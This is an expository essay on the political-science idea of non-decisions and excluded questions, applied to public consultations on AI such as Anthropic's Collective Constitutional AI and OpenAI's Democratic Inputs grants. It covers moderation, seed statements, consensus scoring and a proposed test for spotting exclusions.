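# Non-decisions and excluded questions in public consultations on AI

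## What is a non-decision, and what does it have to do with consultations on AI?

In a public consultation on artificial intelligence (AI), a company or government asks people outside it for their views on questions such as how a chatbot should answer or how schools and hospitals should use AI. Before anyone takes part, the organiser chooses the question and its limits. Together these form the remit, which determines which views can count as an answer. Political scientists have studied such choices since the early 1960s under the name "non-decisions", meaning acts or rules that stop a demand from reaching the point where somebody could decide it.

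In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a public consultation with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that designs ways for the public to steer technology. They invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants could vote on rules already in the list or write new ones. They could say whether the chatbot should give balanced information or adapt to people with disabilities, but they had no vote on whether Anthropic should build it at all. A participant could have raised that question in the box for new rules, but the organisers filtered out entries they judged irrelevant. Any statement that passed the filter would still have had to become an instruction to a chatbot that already existed.

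### From New Haven to the second face of power

The vocabulary came out of a debate over who ran New Haven, Connecticut. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether a small elite ruled the city, and he looked for the answer in open disputes. As the political theorist Steven Lukes recounts in *Power* (1974, enlarged in 2005), Dahl examined decisions one at a time in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and the nomination of candidates. He noted who had started the proposal that won, who had vetoed somebody else's, and whose proposals had failed. Then he added up the successes and defeats, and ranked the people with the largest share of all the successes as the most influential. Different groups prevailed on different issues, so Dahl concluded that the city had no ruling elite.

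This is a reasonable way to find out who wins open disputes, and Lukes grants that it could have identified an elite in a city where one dominated the decisions. But it only works when there is a dispute to study, and Dahl held that an issue hardly exists until a significant part of the politically active population pays attention to it. The public does rather well if the chatbot exercise is scored the same way, because rules that both of the main opinion groups supported went into the final list, and Anthropic trained a model on that list. The scoring leaves out any proposal that nobody could enter, so it does not count such a proposal as a defeat.

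E. E. Schattschneider gave a reason to expect such blanks a year before Dahl's book came out. He wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that every form of political organisation exploits some conflicts and suppresses others, because "organization is the mobilization of bias". The mobilisation of bias has come to mean the standing values, rules and procedures of an institution that favour some issues and shut others out. It can occur without anyone acting in bad faith, and it does not always serve a minority. Later writers gave the example of opponents of the Vietnam War, who faced a bias that suited most of their fellow citizens.

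Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, colleagues at Bryn Mawr College, turned Schattschneider's idea against Dahl in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). Stone (2006) notes that they wanted to describe a basic feature of politics that both Dahl and his older rivals had missed, not to defend those rivals' belief in local elites. Dahl had measured the first face of power, which A exercises by winning when A and B disagree over a decision. A exercises the second face by keeping an issue from being decided at all. A works on values and procedures until the public process takes up only issues that are "comparatively innocuous" for A.

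*Bachrach and Baratz*, a summary of the article written for a course on organisational theory, retells one of its examples, in which a professor goes to a meeting ready to raise a complaint but drops it at the last moment. He sees that colleagues may not back him and that the existing structure makes change close to impossible. The summary adds a case from a school district its writers knew. The administrators' agenda there included lawn-mowers and filing deadlines, but cameras in the hallways came up only as an announcement.

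*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) distinguishes non-decision-making from deciding to do nothing. A council that debates a bypass and rejects it has made a decision. A non-decision situation exists when the prevailing values, rules and power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue. The paper's example comes from a study of a small town, "Springdale", whose school administrators had serious complaints. They kept quiet, though nobody had told them to, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote, and that people without professional training held most of the leading posts.

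Later writers quote the definition of a non-decision from *Power and Poverty* (1970), in which Bachrach and Baratz also reported on anti-poverty politics in Baltimore. They defined it as a decision that suppresses or thwarts an open or latent challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. They then listed the points at which a demand can be blocked: before anyone voices it, while it is still covert, on its way to the body that could decide it, or, failing all that, when officials carry out the policy. Each has a counterpart in a consultation. The remit may discourage people from raising a question, a facilitator may not pass it on from the breakout room, a moderator may delete it, and the writer of the final summary may omit it.

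The 1970 wording made a non-decision a kind of decision, whereas in 1963 a non-decision situation had required no decision by anybody. Lukes attributes the change to critics who had complained that nobody can observe a non-event. The new wording was very broad, and Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, reasonably objected that a decision-maker now seemed to commit a non-decision every time he won. The term is useful in a narrower sense, in which a non-decision stops a demand before anyone can decide on it. This excludes proposals that get a hearing and lose, such as "AI should not give advice", which somebody proposed in the chatbot exercise but too few others supported. It also helps to distinguish the act or rule that stops a demand from the standing bias behind it, since Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that Bachrach and Baratz had blurred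 covert control with bias in general.

Any remit leaves out countless questions, and most of these omissions wrong nobody. Bachrach and Baratz therefore looked for a grievance. If nobody holds one, openly or covertly, the observer has to presume that people agree with things as they are. An excluded question is thus one that affected people consider important and that a consultation's remit, format or handling keeps out, though how an outsider could prove this is disputed. For Bachrach and Baratz, the exclusions that matter most are those of "key" issues, which challenge the power or authority of the people who dominate the process. Asking whether a developer may build its next model plainly challenges the developer's authority over its product, while asking whether its chatbot should sound more neutral hardly does.

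### Four ways to make a non-decision

*Power and Poverty* lists four forms, running roughly from the crudest to the least visible.

1. Force. An organiser who had guards remove people from a public hearing for raising a forbidden question would be using it. The example is imaginary, and force is the form one would least expect in a consultation.
2. Threats, or rewards that buy off a critic, which is co-optation. A ministry might hint that a charity which campaigns against the remit will lose its seat on the advisory panel. New Haven had a milder real case. Its mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a Citizens Action Commission on urban renewal, and Wolfinger describes how he converted and co-opted its members, until by the early 1960s people in the city regarded it as the mayor's creature. Wolfinger told the story to show that business had not controlled the mayor, but the mechanism is the same.
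3. An appeal to an existing norm or procedure. In the chatbot exercise CIP moderated the entries by criteria fixed beforehand, which ruled out irrelevant and technically infeasible statements and those about product capabilities. One rejected entry began "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". Whatever its merits, that is a proposal about who may have the product, not about how the product should talk. Anthropic did not say which criterion it failed, and conceded that reasonable people could disagree with the moderators' choices.
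4. A change to the rules. In early pilots of the same exercise people proposed statements outside its scope, so the organisers added 21 seed statements, which are example statements that show participants what counts as a fitting contribution. Whether this suppressed a challenge depends on what the people in the pilots were trying to say. The one off-topic entry that Anthropic printed from its pilots is gibberish, and if the rest were like it, the new rule suppressed only noise.

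*Nondecision-Making* (Jordan-Zachery, 2018) adds the case in which the weaker party anticipates trouble and never makes the demand, as the Springdale administrators did. A consultation can easily cause this. A participant who reads a screenful of examples beginning "The AI should" may conclude that a more basic objection belongs somewhere else.

All of this assumes that people already have a demand, which something then blocks. Lukes (2012) describes a third dimension of power, which affects what people want. The powerful may shape perceptions and preferences, intentionally or not, so that people come to see their place in an arrangement as natural or unchangeable. No conflict appears, and a survey would find people content. Applied to AI, the claim would be that people have heard for years that the technology is inevitable and now think only about how to live with it, so they would not ask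 whether to build it even in a wide-open consultation. Lukes concedes that it is hard to tell such a consensus from a genuine one. He also reports the contrary view of James Scott, who studied slavery and serfdom and held that dominated people generally know their grievances but hide them.

### Who sets the remit

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of CIP, treat the choice of question as a design problem. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says that an organiser has to settle, among other things, what decision the exercise should affect, whom to ask and how to phrase the question. In all the common kinds of consultation, the organiser normally settles these before the public arrives. The room left for questions the organiser did not ask varies.

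Online voting looks like the most open form of consultation. On Polis, the open-source platform behind the chatbot exercise, people vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on, while software sorts the voters into opinion groups. The organiser writes the opening prompt, usually supplies the seed statements, and appoints the moderators. Participants can raise new questions, but whether others get to vote on them depends heavily on the moderators.

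The sponsor of a survey, often with a polling firm, writes the questions and usually the possible answers. The great strength of surveys is that a good sample lets the sponsor draw conclusions about a whole population. But respondents can add almost nothing, and the data don't show which questions the sponsor left out.

In a written call for evidence, a ministry, regulator or parliamentary committee publishes the scope and a list of questions. Anyone may reply, including to object that the questions are the wrong ones, though replying is easier for organisations with staff and lawyers than for individuals. The main filter comes at the end, when officials sort the replies under their own headings and summarise them.

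A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. The parliament, ministry or council that commissions the assembly normally writes the question, and the organising team picks the speakers and the reading. Members spend long enough on the subject to notice if something is missing, and may say so in their report, but the commissioning body can ignore them. CIP and OpenAI have used the related name "alignment assembly" for pilots in which a varied group of people discuss their needs, hopes and fears about AI.

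Gaventa's *Finding the Spaces for Change* draws a lesson from Lukes's work for all public participation. An opportunity to take part does not automatically lead to change, and one has to look at how the space for participation came about.

### How a written constitution steers a model

The way developers train models partly explains why the chatbot exercise was about behaviour. A language model learns from examples and feedback; nobody writes its answers one by one. A constitution, in Anthropic's sense, is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train a model's behaviour.

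In the 2023 version of the method, the developer kept a large store of prompts, each with two possible responses. A second model, the grader, received a principle, typically of the form "Choose the response that is more X", and picked the response that fit it better. The developer used these picks to train a preference model, which scored responses, and then trained the original model further to produce responses that scored well. After enough comparisons, the principles shaped the model's answers, although the model did not consult the list when a user asked a question.

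The list is only one influence on how a model behaves. Anthropic reports that its first attempts produced models that replied to "hey" by apologising for earlier harmful responses. The training data gave too much weight to harmlessness, and the team fixed this by reducing that weight.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. It too gives the people who train and test a model a written standard to work toward, and outsiders a text they can dispute.

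It is easy to consult the public on a text of this kind. Participants wrote statements such as "The AI should not do X", and Anthropic's team merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions to the grader. Three statements about racism and discrimination, for example, became a single principle. The team then trained two small models that were identical except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's own. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The two constitutions shared only about half of their concepts and values, so the public had made a real difference to the text, and the company measured no loss from using it. Still, the team found the work harder than expected and doubted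 that they could have done it without the method's original developers close at hand.

A grader in this procedure cannot answer "Do not build this model". The grader chooses between two responses to a prompt, and that choice cannot settle whether the company trains a model, when it releases one, or whose data goes into it. The exercise matched the claims made for public input, which were about model behaviour. Lovitt, Liao and colleagues (2024), who wrote the exercise up as a research paper, start from a growing consensus that developers "should not be the sole deciders" of how language models behave, and CIP likewise called public input into model behaviour crucial.

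Organisers may ask about behaviour because they can turn the answers into training, or because the answers are, in Bachrach and Baratz's word, innocuous to them. Both may be true, and an observer cannot tell from the remit alone which reason weighed more. Bachrach and Baratz would probably not have cared much about the motive. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they argued that in a reasonably stable polity power lies mainly with those who shape norms, precedents and procedures, and less with those who decide agendas. A training method that can use only rules about responses is such a procedure, and it narrows the agenda even when everyone running it means well.

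### Two senses of legitimacy

Anthropic published the judgement calls behind its exercise partly because it expected questions about the democratic legitimacy of AI to become more prominent. Legitimacy gives a decision-maker the right to decide, or gives others reason to accept the decision even if they disagree with it. Perceived legitimacy is how far people regard a decision as rightly made, and surveys can measure it.

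People may accept an outcome they dislike because they accept the procedure that produced it. In 1963 Bachrach and Baratz imagined a Southern town under a court order to desegregate its schools, where one group of white moderates thinks the order is wrong but complies because it regards the judicial process as legitimate. A consultation may have the same effect on people whose favourite rule lost the vote, and also on people who never got to vote on the issue they cared about. Lukes points to a relevant passage in Dahl, who says that the people of New Haven in the early nineteenth century believed the patricians who ran the town had a legitimate claim to govern. A pollster there would have found high perceived legitimacy, but that finding would not have shown whether the patricians had any right to govern.

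## How can one show that a question was kept off an agenda?

A question's absence from a consultation doesn't prove that someone kept it off the agenda, because every consultation leaves out most of the questions it could include. For example, a ministry might consult on AI in schools with a list of forty questions that doesn't include whether schools should use AI at all. A critic might call this a non-decision. The ministry may have blocked the question, but it may also have forgotten it, left it to another body, or seen no sign that anyone cared.

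Hardly anyone in the original debate denied that some people have far more say over agendas than others; the disagreement was about proof. *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) quotes a guess by Dahl himself that the publisher Henry Luce had a thousand or ten thousand times more control than Dahl did over the alternatives offered in a national election. Bachrach and Baratz granted in 1963 that a non-decision, being a non-event, is invisible, but they held that an observer can still see the grievance that never became an issue and the rules and values that stood in its way. The observer could also infer intent from behaviour, as courts do all the time.

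### What the critics said

Wolfinger argued in 1971 that studying non-decisions was unworkable because it rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that are hard or impossible to get. He added that even the data researchers could get would not support sensible conclusions about who holds power.

Some of his strongest evidence came from Bachrach and Baratz's own research in Baltimore. They had counted both conservative appointments to municipal boards and liberal majorities on municipal task forces as non-decisions. They also counted the main business association's support for racial integration, because in their view it deepened the split between middle-class and militant black residents and so weakened the militants. If conservative and liberal appointments both qualify, it is hard to see which appointments would not. They had also warned that questioning the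 people concerned would achieve little, since those people might be unaware of what had happened or want to hide it.

Silence is ambiguous too. Wolfinger cited a study that identified big businessmen as Seattle's "power structure". Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, a measure against compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to support it in public, and the proposal lost. Anyone who took silence as a sign of weakness would have counted the city's supposed rulers as weak. Wolfinger also pointed to the economist Mancur Olson's argument that staying out of collective action can be rational, because one person's effort hardly changes the result. Everyone in a town may therefore keep quiet even though nobody has silenced them.

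These objections seriously weaken the broad definition of 1970. They are less of a problem for a claim about a single consultation. It is much easier to show that a moderator deleted a question than to show who holds power in Baltimore, because a consultation's remit is usually a public document, its sponsor is known and its participants leave records.

In 1975 Debnam made the narrower complaint that the concept of non-decisions blurred covert control with general bias. Covert control is aimed at particular people or views, whereas a general bias may exclude anybody, including the people in charge. A moderator who deletes criticism of the sponsor is exercising covert control. A limit of 140 characters per statement creates a bias against complicated arguments, which may hinder the sponsor's supporters as much as its critics. Debnam concluded that the concept was suggestive but required nothing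 beyond the ordinary study of decisions.

In their reply, *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz accused Debnam of contradicting himself. He had said that the study of decisions could detect non-decisions, but also that they were non-events nobody could observe. More broadly, they argued that the decision-making model treats norms, precedents and institutions as "givens" and looks for power only within them. They were right on this point, because a researcher who takes the remit as given will not ask what it excluded. But Debnam's distinction between bias and manipulation still holds. Showing that a format is biased does not show that anyone manipulated it, so a critic should say which of the two they are alleging.

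### Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to explain a political non-event with evidence is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson wanted to know why some American cities made an issue of dirty air earlier or more effectively than others. Lukes recounts that Crenson first showed that differences in pollution and in the make-up of the population could not fully explain this. Crenson then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

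US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its ordinance. Crenson argued that people in Gary held back because they anticipated how the company would react. Its "mere reputation for power" was enough, without any threats. Activists who did raise air pollution could not get the company to take a stand. One recalled that executives would agree it was terrible "and pat you on the head", and he thought an open fight might have achieved something. The issue finally emerged largely because of the threat of federal or state action. By Crenson's account, the company influenced the content of Gary's ordinance without taking any action on it.

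To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Crenson analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Dirty air was less likely to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry stayed silent. A strong party generally held the issue back, but where industry was powerful, the party tended to promote the issue to gain influence with industry. Gary had both a powerful company and a strong party, so this suggests that the company was the obstacle there. Crenson also found that issues displace one another. Where people were concerned with business and industrial development, they tended to ignore air pollution.

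The comparison gives evidence of what would otherwise have happened, which Gary's inaction alone could not. The other city had similar residents and equally bad air but acted thirteen years sooner, so Gary's silence needs an explanation. But the two cities differed politically in at least two ways, and a single pair cannot separate the effects of those differences. The data from 51 cities help separate them, but these are correlations based on interviews with leaders. They cannot show that a particular person in Gary kept quiet for fear of US Steel. Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that his cities had become "little more than statistical artifacts".

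Gary was an easy case in one respect because, as Lukes points out, hardly anyone disputes that people would rather not be poisoned, at least if they can have clean air without losing their jobs. A critic of an AI consultation can't similarly assume that people want a vote on how fast a company releases its next AI model, and so needs direct evidence that some of them do.

Luck is a rival explanation for cases in which a group gets its way without acting. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) set out and attack this view, which they attribute to the rational choice theorist Keith Dowding. Dowding follows Brian Barry in defining luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. He holds that some groups are "systematically lucky" because society is arranged so that other people's actions serve them. He argues that their opponents may fail to organise for reasons of their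 own, and that it is a fallacy to infer that somebody must be stopping them. On this account, an AI company whose right to build goes unquestioned may simply benefit from how hard it is to organise millions of mildly worried people.

Lukes and Haglund answer that a group whose interests systematically prevail cannot owe this to chance alone. Powerful actors may have made organising harder, even without any strategy, as American employers can when the law protects workers only weakly against dismissal. This shows that power can lie behind a failure to organise, but not that it did in a given case. Dowding's own criterion is more useful here, because it distinguishes powerful groups from merely lucky ones by whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests. US Steel still had influence over the ordinance after the issue had surfaced, which counts against luck. In a consultation,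 one would look at what the organiser does when a participant raises the missing question. Bachrach and Baratz expected such a challenge to be revealing, because people who had relied on the existing bias would then probably have to use it openly and consciously.

### A working test

The working test below is based on these writers' arguments, though none of them wrote a checklist for consultations. Under this test, an exclusion is a non-decision if all four statements are true of it.

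1. Some affected people held or voiced the demand. This is Bachrach and Baratz's requirement of a grievance, and it disposes of the infinitely many unasked questions, since few of them have anybody behind them. A covert grievance is enough if, as Lukes quotes them, an investigator can observe it in "aborted form". A comment that somebody wrote on a card and a facilitator never read out would qualify.
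2. An identifiable act, rule or format kept it out. Lukes requires anyone who alleges an exercise of power to specify the mechanism. Debnam's distinction belongs here as well: the critic should say whether somebody aimed at this demand or a general rule happened to catch it.
3. Whoever kept it out had a stake in doing so. This comes from the 1970 definition, with its reference to the decision-maker's own interests. In Crenson's cities, the costs of clean air fell mainly on industry.
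4. The forum, or the body behind it, could otherwise have taken it up. Lukes argues that to speak of power at all is to assume that those who exercise it could have acted differently. East Chicago is the sort of evidence that helps.

Debnam held that a community's inaction concerns power if somebody can show that it was intentional. The test instead follows Bachrach and Baratz and leaves motive aside, because outsiders can usually show that an organiser had a stake but can seldom show what the organiser intended. It will sometimes classify an exclusion as a non-decision even though the organiser acted in good faith, so the label doesn't imply bad faith or rule out a good reason for the exclusion.

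The fourth part mentions the body behind the forum because a company can act on demands that its training procedure has no way to use. Filters can also overlap. If the remit bars a question that a moderator would have deleted anyway, removing only one of these filters would not have let the question through. Lukes still counts an actor as exercising power when its act was sufficient for the result, even if something else was sufficient too.

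The test misses cases where power has worked so well that nobody holds the demand, and Bachrach and Baratz came to suspect that their idea of interests was too narrow for these cases. Lukes suggests watching what people do when the power over them weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they see a way out. India's Untouchables seemed to accept the caste system, yet at various times many converted to religions that preached equality. Such evidence is indirect and rarely available for a six-week consultation. So if researchers find nobody who wanted the question asked, the charge of non-decision fails, but that does not prove that people consented to leaving it out.

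### Four exclusions that look alike

The consultations in this part are invented.

A hospital trust has agreed to let a developer train a diagnostic model on patient records in return for a share of the revenue. It invites 200 patients to discuss how the tool should present its results. Forty of them write on comment cards that they want a say in whether the developer gets the records. The facilitators set these cards aside because their guide lists the agreement as out of scope, and the trust's report does not mention them. The trust could still withdraw from the agreement without penalty for another six months. This is a non-decision because patients made a demand, the facilitators excluded it under the guide, and the trust was free to reconsider the agreement but stood to lose money if it withdrew.

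Participants see something similar in ordinary scoping. A town library asks its members which tasks a new catalogue assistant should handle, and a dozen of them ask for longer Sunday opening instead. The librarian, who has nothing to gain from suppressing the requests, forwards them to the council's budget consultation, which opens the following month and covers opening hours. *Nondecision-Making* gives two reasons why issues drop off an agenda: they threaten someone, or too many items compete for limited space. Here the reason is plainly space, and the requests still reach people who can decide on them. If the council then sent them back to the library as a matter for librarians, the two bodies would together have blocked them, and one would have to apply the test to both.

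A question can also be left out by oversight. Here too, nobody has a stake in excluding it, but there is no other forum where it will be raised. For example, a university surveys students about an AI system that comments on their essays, and nobody drafting the survey thinks of students who write in a second language. Several of them complain, and the university adds a question within a week. If it had ignored the complaints, oversight would have become a less convincing excuse. Lukes makes a similar point about a drug company that did not know its product was dangerous, arguing that ignorance is no defence for those who could have found out.

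A question excluded because it is technically irrelevant fails the fourth part of the test. Suppose a weather service consults the public on a forecasting model, and someone proposes that the model should make it rain less at weekends. Neither a forum nor the service could act on that. Another participant writes that the service should not launch the model until it has been through a winter of trials. A moderator might reject this as technically irrelevant too, because it is not an instruction to a model and the software has no field for it. That would be a mistake, because the service sets its own launch date and could act on the proposal even though it does not fit the consultation's format.

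### Where to look for traces

One way to start is to look for matters that get much less open debate than their practical importance would lead one to expect, as Reynolds (2019) proposes in *Not Up for Discussion*, a commentary on corruption in health systems. This identifies only possible exclusions, since the organiser may judge importance differently. Evidence that a question was kept off the agenda has to come from the records of the consultation and from what people say outside it.

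- Remits. The useful comparison is between the remit and the decisions that the organiser still had open on the day it was published. A contract signed the week before may explain a gap, and earlier drafts may show that somebody took a question out.
- Seed statements. One should check whether any example contests the project itself, and whether the organiser changed the set after a pilot.
- Moderation logs. A good log lists each rejected entry with the reason for rejecting it. If moderators threw out hostile entries as off-topic and let equally off-topic praise through, that points to covert control. Even-handed use of a narrow rule points to bias. An organiser who publishes no log leaves the matter unsettled, and the gap is not proof of guilt.
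- Answer options. A survey on how a hospital should introduce an AI tool might offer "gradually", "quickly" and "after staff training". Someone who opposes the tool has no box to tick. Such people may turn up among the skipped answers or under "other", if the pollster publishes those.
- Raw submissions set against summaries. A researcher can count how many replies raised a point and then see whether the official summary reports it, and how prominently. The count shows that the demand reached the organiser. It does not show what share of the public holds it, because people choose for themselves whether to reply.
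- Rival consultations. Gaventa distinguishes closed spaces, where only power-holders decide, from invited ones and from those that people with less power create for themselves, as *Power dynamics and participation within humanitarian coordination groups* explains. When a question comes up repeatedly in a forum that campaigners have set up and never in the official one, the demand clearly exists. Campaigners care more than most people, however, so their forum says little about how widespread it is. Two invited consultations with similar participants and different remits would come closest to Crenson's pair of cities.

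## What have AI companies let the public decide?

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have consulted roughly 5,000 people about AI, nearly always asking how a product should behave or how people should use it. In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) describe such exercises as projects that the companies commissioned. The word fits because the company that would act on the answers also helped choose the question.

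### From 1,127 proposals to 75 principles

Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise Anthropic ran with CIP in 2023, has an unusually full public record. Readers can follow a proposal from the recruitment of the person who wrote it to the trained model, and see where it could drop out.

The team recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and aimed to match the country in age, gender, income and geography. They first asked people what they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and what news they had read in the past four months. Only those who picked generative AI or ChatGPT both times could take part. Anthropic says that pilots without this screen attracted spam. The team assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than having read about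 generative AI and discussed it. The screen excluded people who had taken no interest in chatbots but might have to deal with one at work. Nobody knows whether they would have been more likely to question the need for chatbots.

The organisers modified Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. It also meant that people had usually read 30 examples of what the organisers wanted before they wrote anything.

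The first examples were the 21 seed statements, which the organisers added after the pilots to keep proposals within scope. Anthropic adapted seven of them from its own constitution and tried to include a range of opinions, with one seed for free speech and another for putting marginalised communities first. Every seed begins with "The AI", and none concerns whether to build the system, when to release it or whose data to train it on. Even the seed on danger to humanity concerns how the AI should behave: "The AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity."

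Anthropic thinks the seed statements are unlikely to have changed the final list much, because 275 statements passed moderation and mainly the earliest voters saw the seeds. This is plausible for which rules won, but less convincing for the scope of what participants proposed. The seeds were meant to keep people within scope, and later participants read statements by earlier ones who had seen them.

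Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators removed about three-quarters of them. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful, unintelligible or irrelevant entries, but reworded entries instead where they could. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI. Anthropic doesn't break down the removals by reason, so it is unclear how many proposals were removed as irrelevant.

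The statements that moderators removed as irrelevant included "The AI should report illegal activity" and "The AI should be up to date with all current events". Anthropic's reason was that the model could not report anything, and that keeping it up to date would take more than a change to its constitution. This describes a limit of the training method, but the company could train a model on newer text. Neither statement challenged Anthropic's authority, but the same criterion would also have removed "The company should test this for another year before releasing it."

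Anthropic's paper includes only a handful of the hundreds of statements the team removed. None of these examples is about whether to build the system, how fast to release it or whether to use people's data, but they are too few to show whether any participant raised those questions. The team also offered participants a feedback form and says that nobody used it to report a bad experience. The team posted the anonymised public input on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, where readers can look for further evidence.

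The moderators removed some statements about how the company develops its models, but they allowed "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Participants voted on that statement and it failed for lack of support, so it was a defeat rather than a non-decision.

The team kept other proposals but changed them. One participant wrote that AI "should only be used as a tool for good", which is most naturally read as a demand on the people who own and use AI. The team merged it with similar entries into a principle for the grader, which was to prefer the response "most oriented towards the good". Several people wrote that AI should never control or rule humans, and this became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". Anthropic tried to change the wording as little as possible and acknowledged that its rewording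 might distort what people meant. But the template only allowed principles about properties of a response, so the team had to turn demands on companies or governments into criteria for judging text.

### How a statement made the cut

The team ranked the surviving statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), a measure that rewards agreement across opinion groups. The software first sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and here it found two. For each statement it then estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the results:

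GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over every group g

The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group does. If 85% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The cut-off came out at 0.723, so the statement is excluded even though 85% of all participants support it. With 86% agreement in each group, it would score 0.7396 and be included.

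Multiplying the groups' agreement rates prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. If one group makes up 90% of participants, and 99% of it agrees with a statement while only 70% of the other group does, overall support is about 96%. But the score is 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693, and the statement fails.

The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at an agreement score of 0.723, a figure nobody had chosen in advance. They wanted a text of similar length and density so that the training would be more likely to work, and they concede that there was no "true" reference point. The median score was 0.70, so at least half of the statements put to a vote missed the list. The team then merged the 95 ideas into 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective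 Constitutional AI public input process* prints alongside the company's own 58.

A statement that the moderators removed has no score, whereas a score of 0 would mean that a whole group had rejected it. The published statistics therefore describe only the proposals that reached a vote. One of these statistics, a polarisation index, is 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree. If 80% agree and 5% disagree, the gap is 0.75 and the index is 0.25, which was also the median. Anthropic took such low figures as a hint that public participation in AI might transcend partisan divides. That may be true of rules for a polite and truthful chatbot, which few people would oppose, but the figures are not evidence about more basic questions, because nobody voted on those.

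Anthropic trained a research model on the result, but its paper contains no promise to use the public's text in a product. The team had not addressed public input into "organizational or governance decisions", and they warned that their work could do harm by distracting from such input or by making their method look suited to it. They also said they did not take lightly the possibility of invoking "democratic legitimacy or public will" to justify a model's principles.

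### Ten grants and six assumptions

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting up a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow. The announcement, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), required these rules to stay within the law. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the grants covered only model behaviour, though OpenAI recognised that other matters, such as usage guidelines and economic impact, could also benefit from democratic oversight.

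OpenAI gave applicants a list of policy questions to work from and encouraged questions that called for more than a yes or no. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants an informative discussion, but it steers people away from asking whether to build something at all. It does not explain why the scope left out the pace of release, since "How long should a company test a model before releasing it?" also calls for more than a yes or no.

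Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the money, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program*, read the call and the ten winning teams' reports, and interviewed or wrote to members of several teams. They found six assumptions that nearly everyone shared:

1. Participation must work at a large scale.
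2. Its object is a single, general-purpose model.
3. One form of participation suits all people and topics.
4. The goal is to extract abstract principles.
5. People should reach consensus on these principles.
6. The participants should be statistically representative.

Much of this came from the call itself. OpenAI required at least 500 participants per experiment and gave as an example an imaginary system much like Polis. One team told the two researchers that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or should not do. Most teams therefore asked the public for solutions rather than problems. People who are uneasy about AI but have no rule to propose can contribute little to such an exercise, and a proposal to do without AI does not fit it at all.

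The second assumption has a similar effect. If the discussion starts from a general model the company has already built, participants can adjust the model but cannot say that their school or clinic needs a small specialised one, or none. Moats and Ganguly think keeping the problem open matters most because participants "might see AI itself as a problem". They warn that participation can make AI look inevitable even when participants criticise it.

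The researchers tried a more open format in a focus group with teachers in Kolkata. They expected complaints that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western, but the teachers did not mind references to foxes and lazy dogs. One teacher worried instead that if schools across India used the tool, students would learn to predict the questions. The discussion raised a concern the researchers had not foreseen, which supports their argument about format, but it does not support the idea that people would reject AI if allowed to. The group was also tiny, came from the researchers' personal networks and began by using ChatGPT.

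The funded teams varied more than the list of assumptions suggests. Case Law for AI had people choose between answers to concrete situations, such as how to advise someone whose guest refuses to leave. Recursive Public mapped disagreements and treated them as the start of a negotiation, and Ubuntu-AI worked on artists' control over the use of their work. Teams also reported that OpenAI left them alone after paying them. The call for proposals limited the range of projects, but a determined team could still take an unusual approach.

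Questions may drop out of a consultation without a moderator removing them. The Inclusive AI team, which worked with disabled people in the US and people from the Global South, found that participants who trusted AI and those who distrusted it differed in how satisfied they were with the process. OpenAI noted that people anxious about AI were perhaps less willing to take part. If so, the people most likely to raise a basic objection would also be the most likely to stay away, and even a complete moderation log would not record their absence.

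OpenAI said that the experiments would not bind it. Moats and Ganguly quote a conference speaker, Marci Harris, who argued that an exercise with nothing at stake is merely "market research". That criticism is harsh on a pilot, since no sensible organisation would bind itself to the output of ten untested methods. It is fairer to ask whether anything was at stake in the work that followed. Rappler, a news organisation that was one of the ten grantees, reported that OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build on the prototypes.

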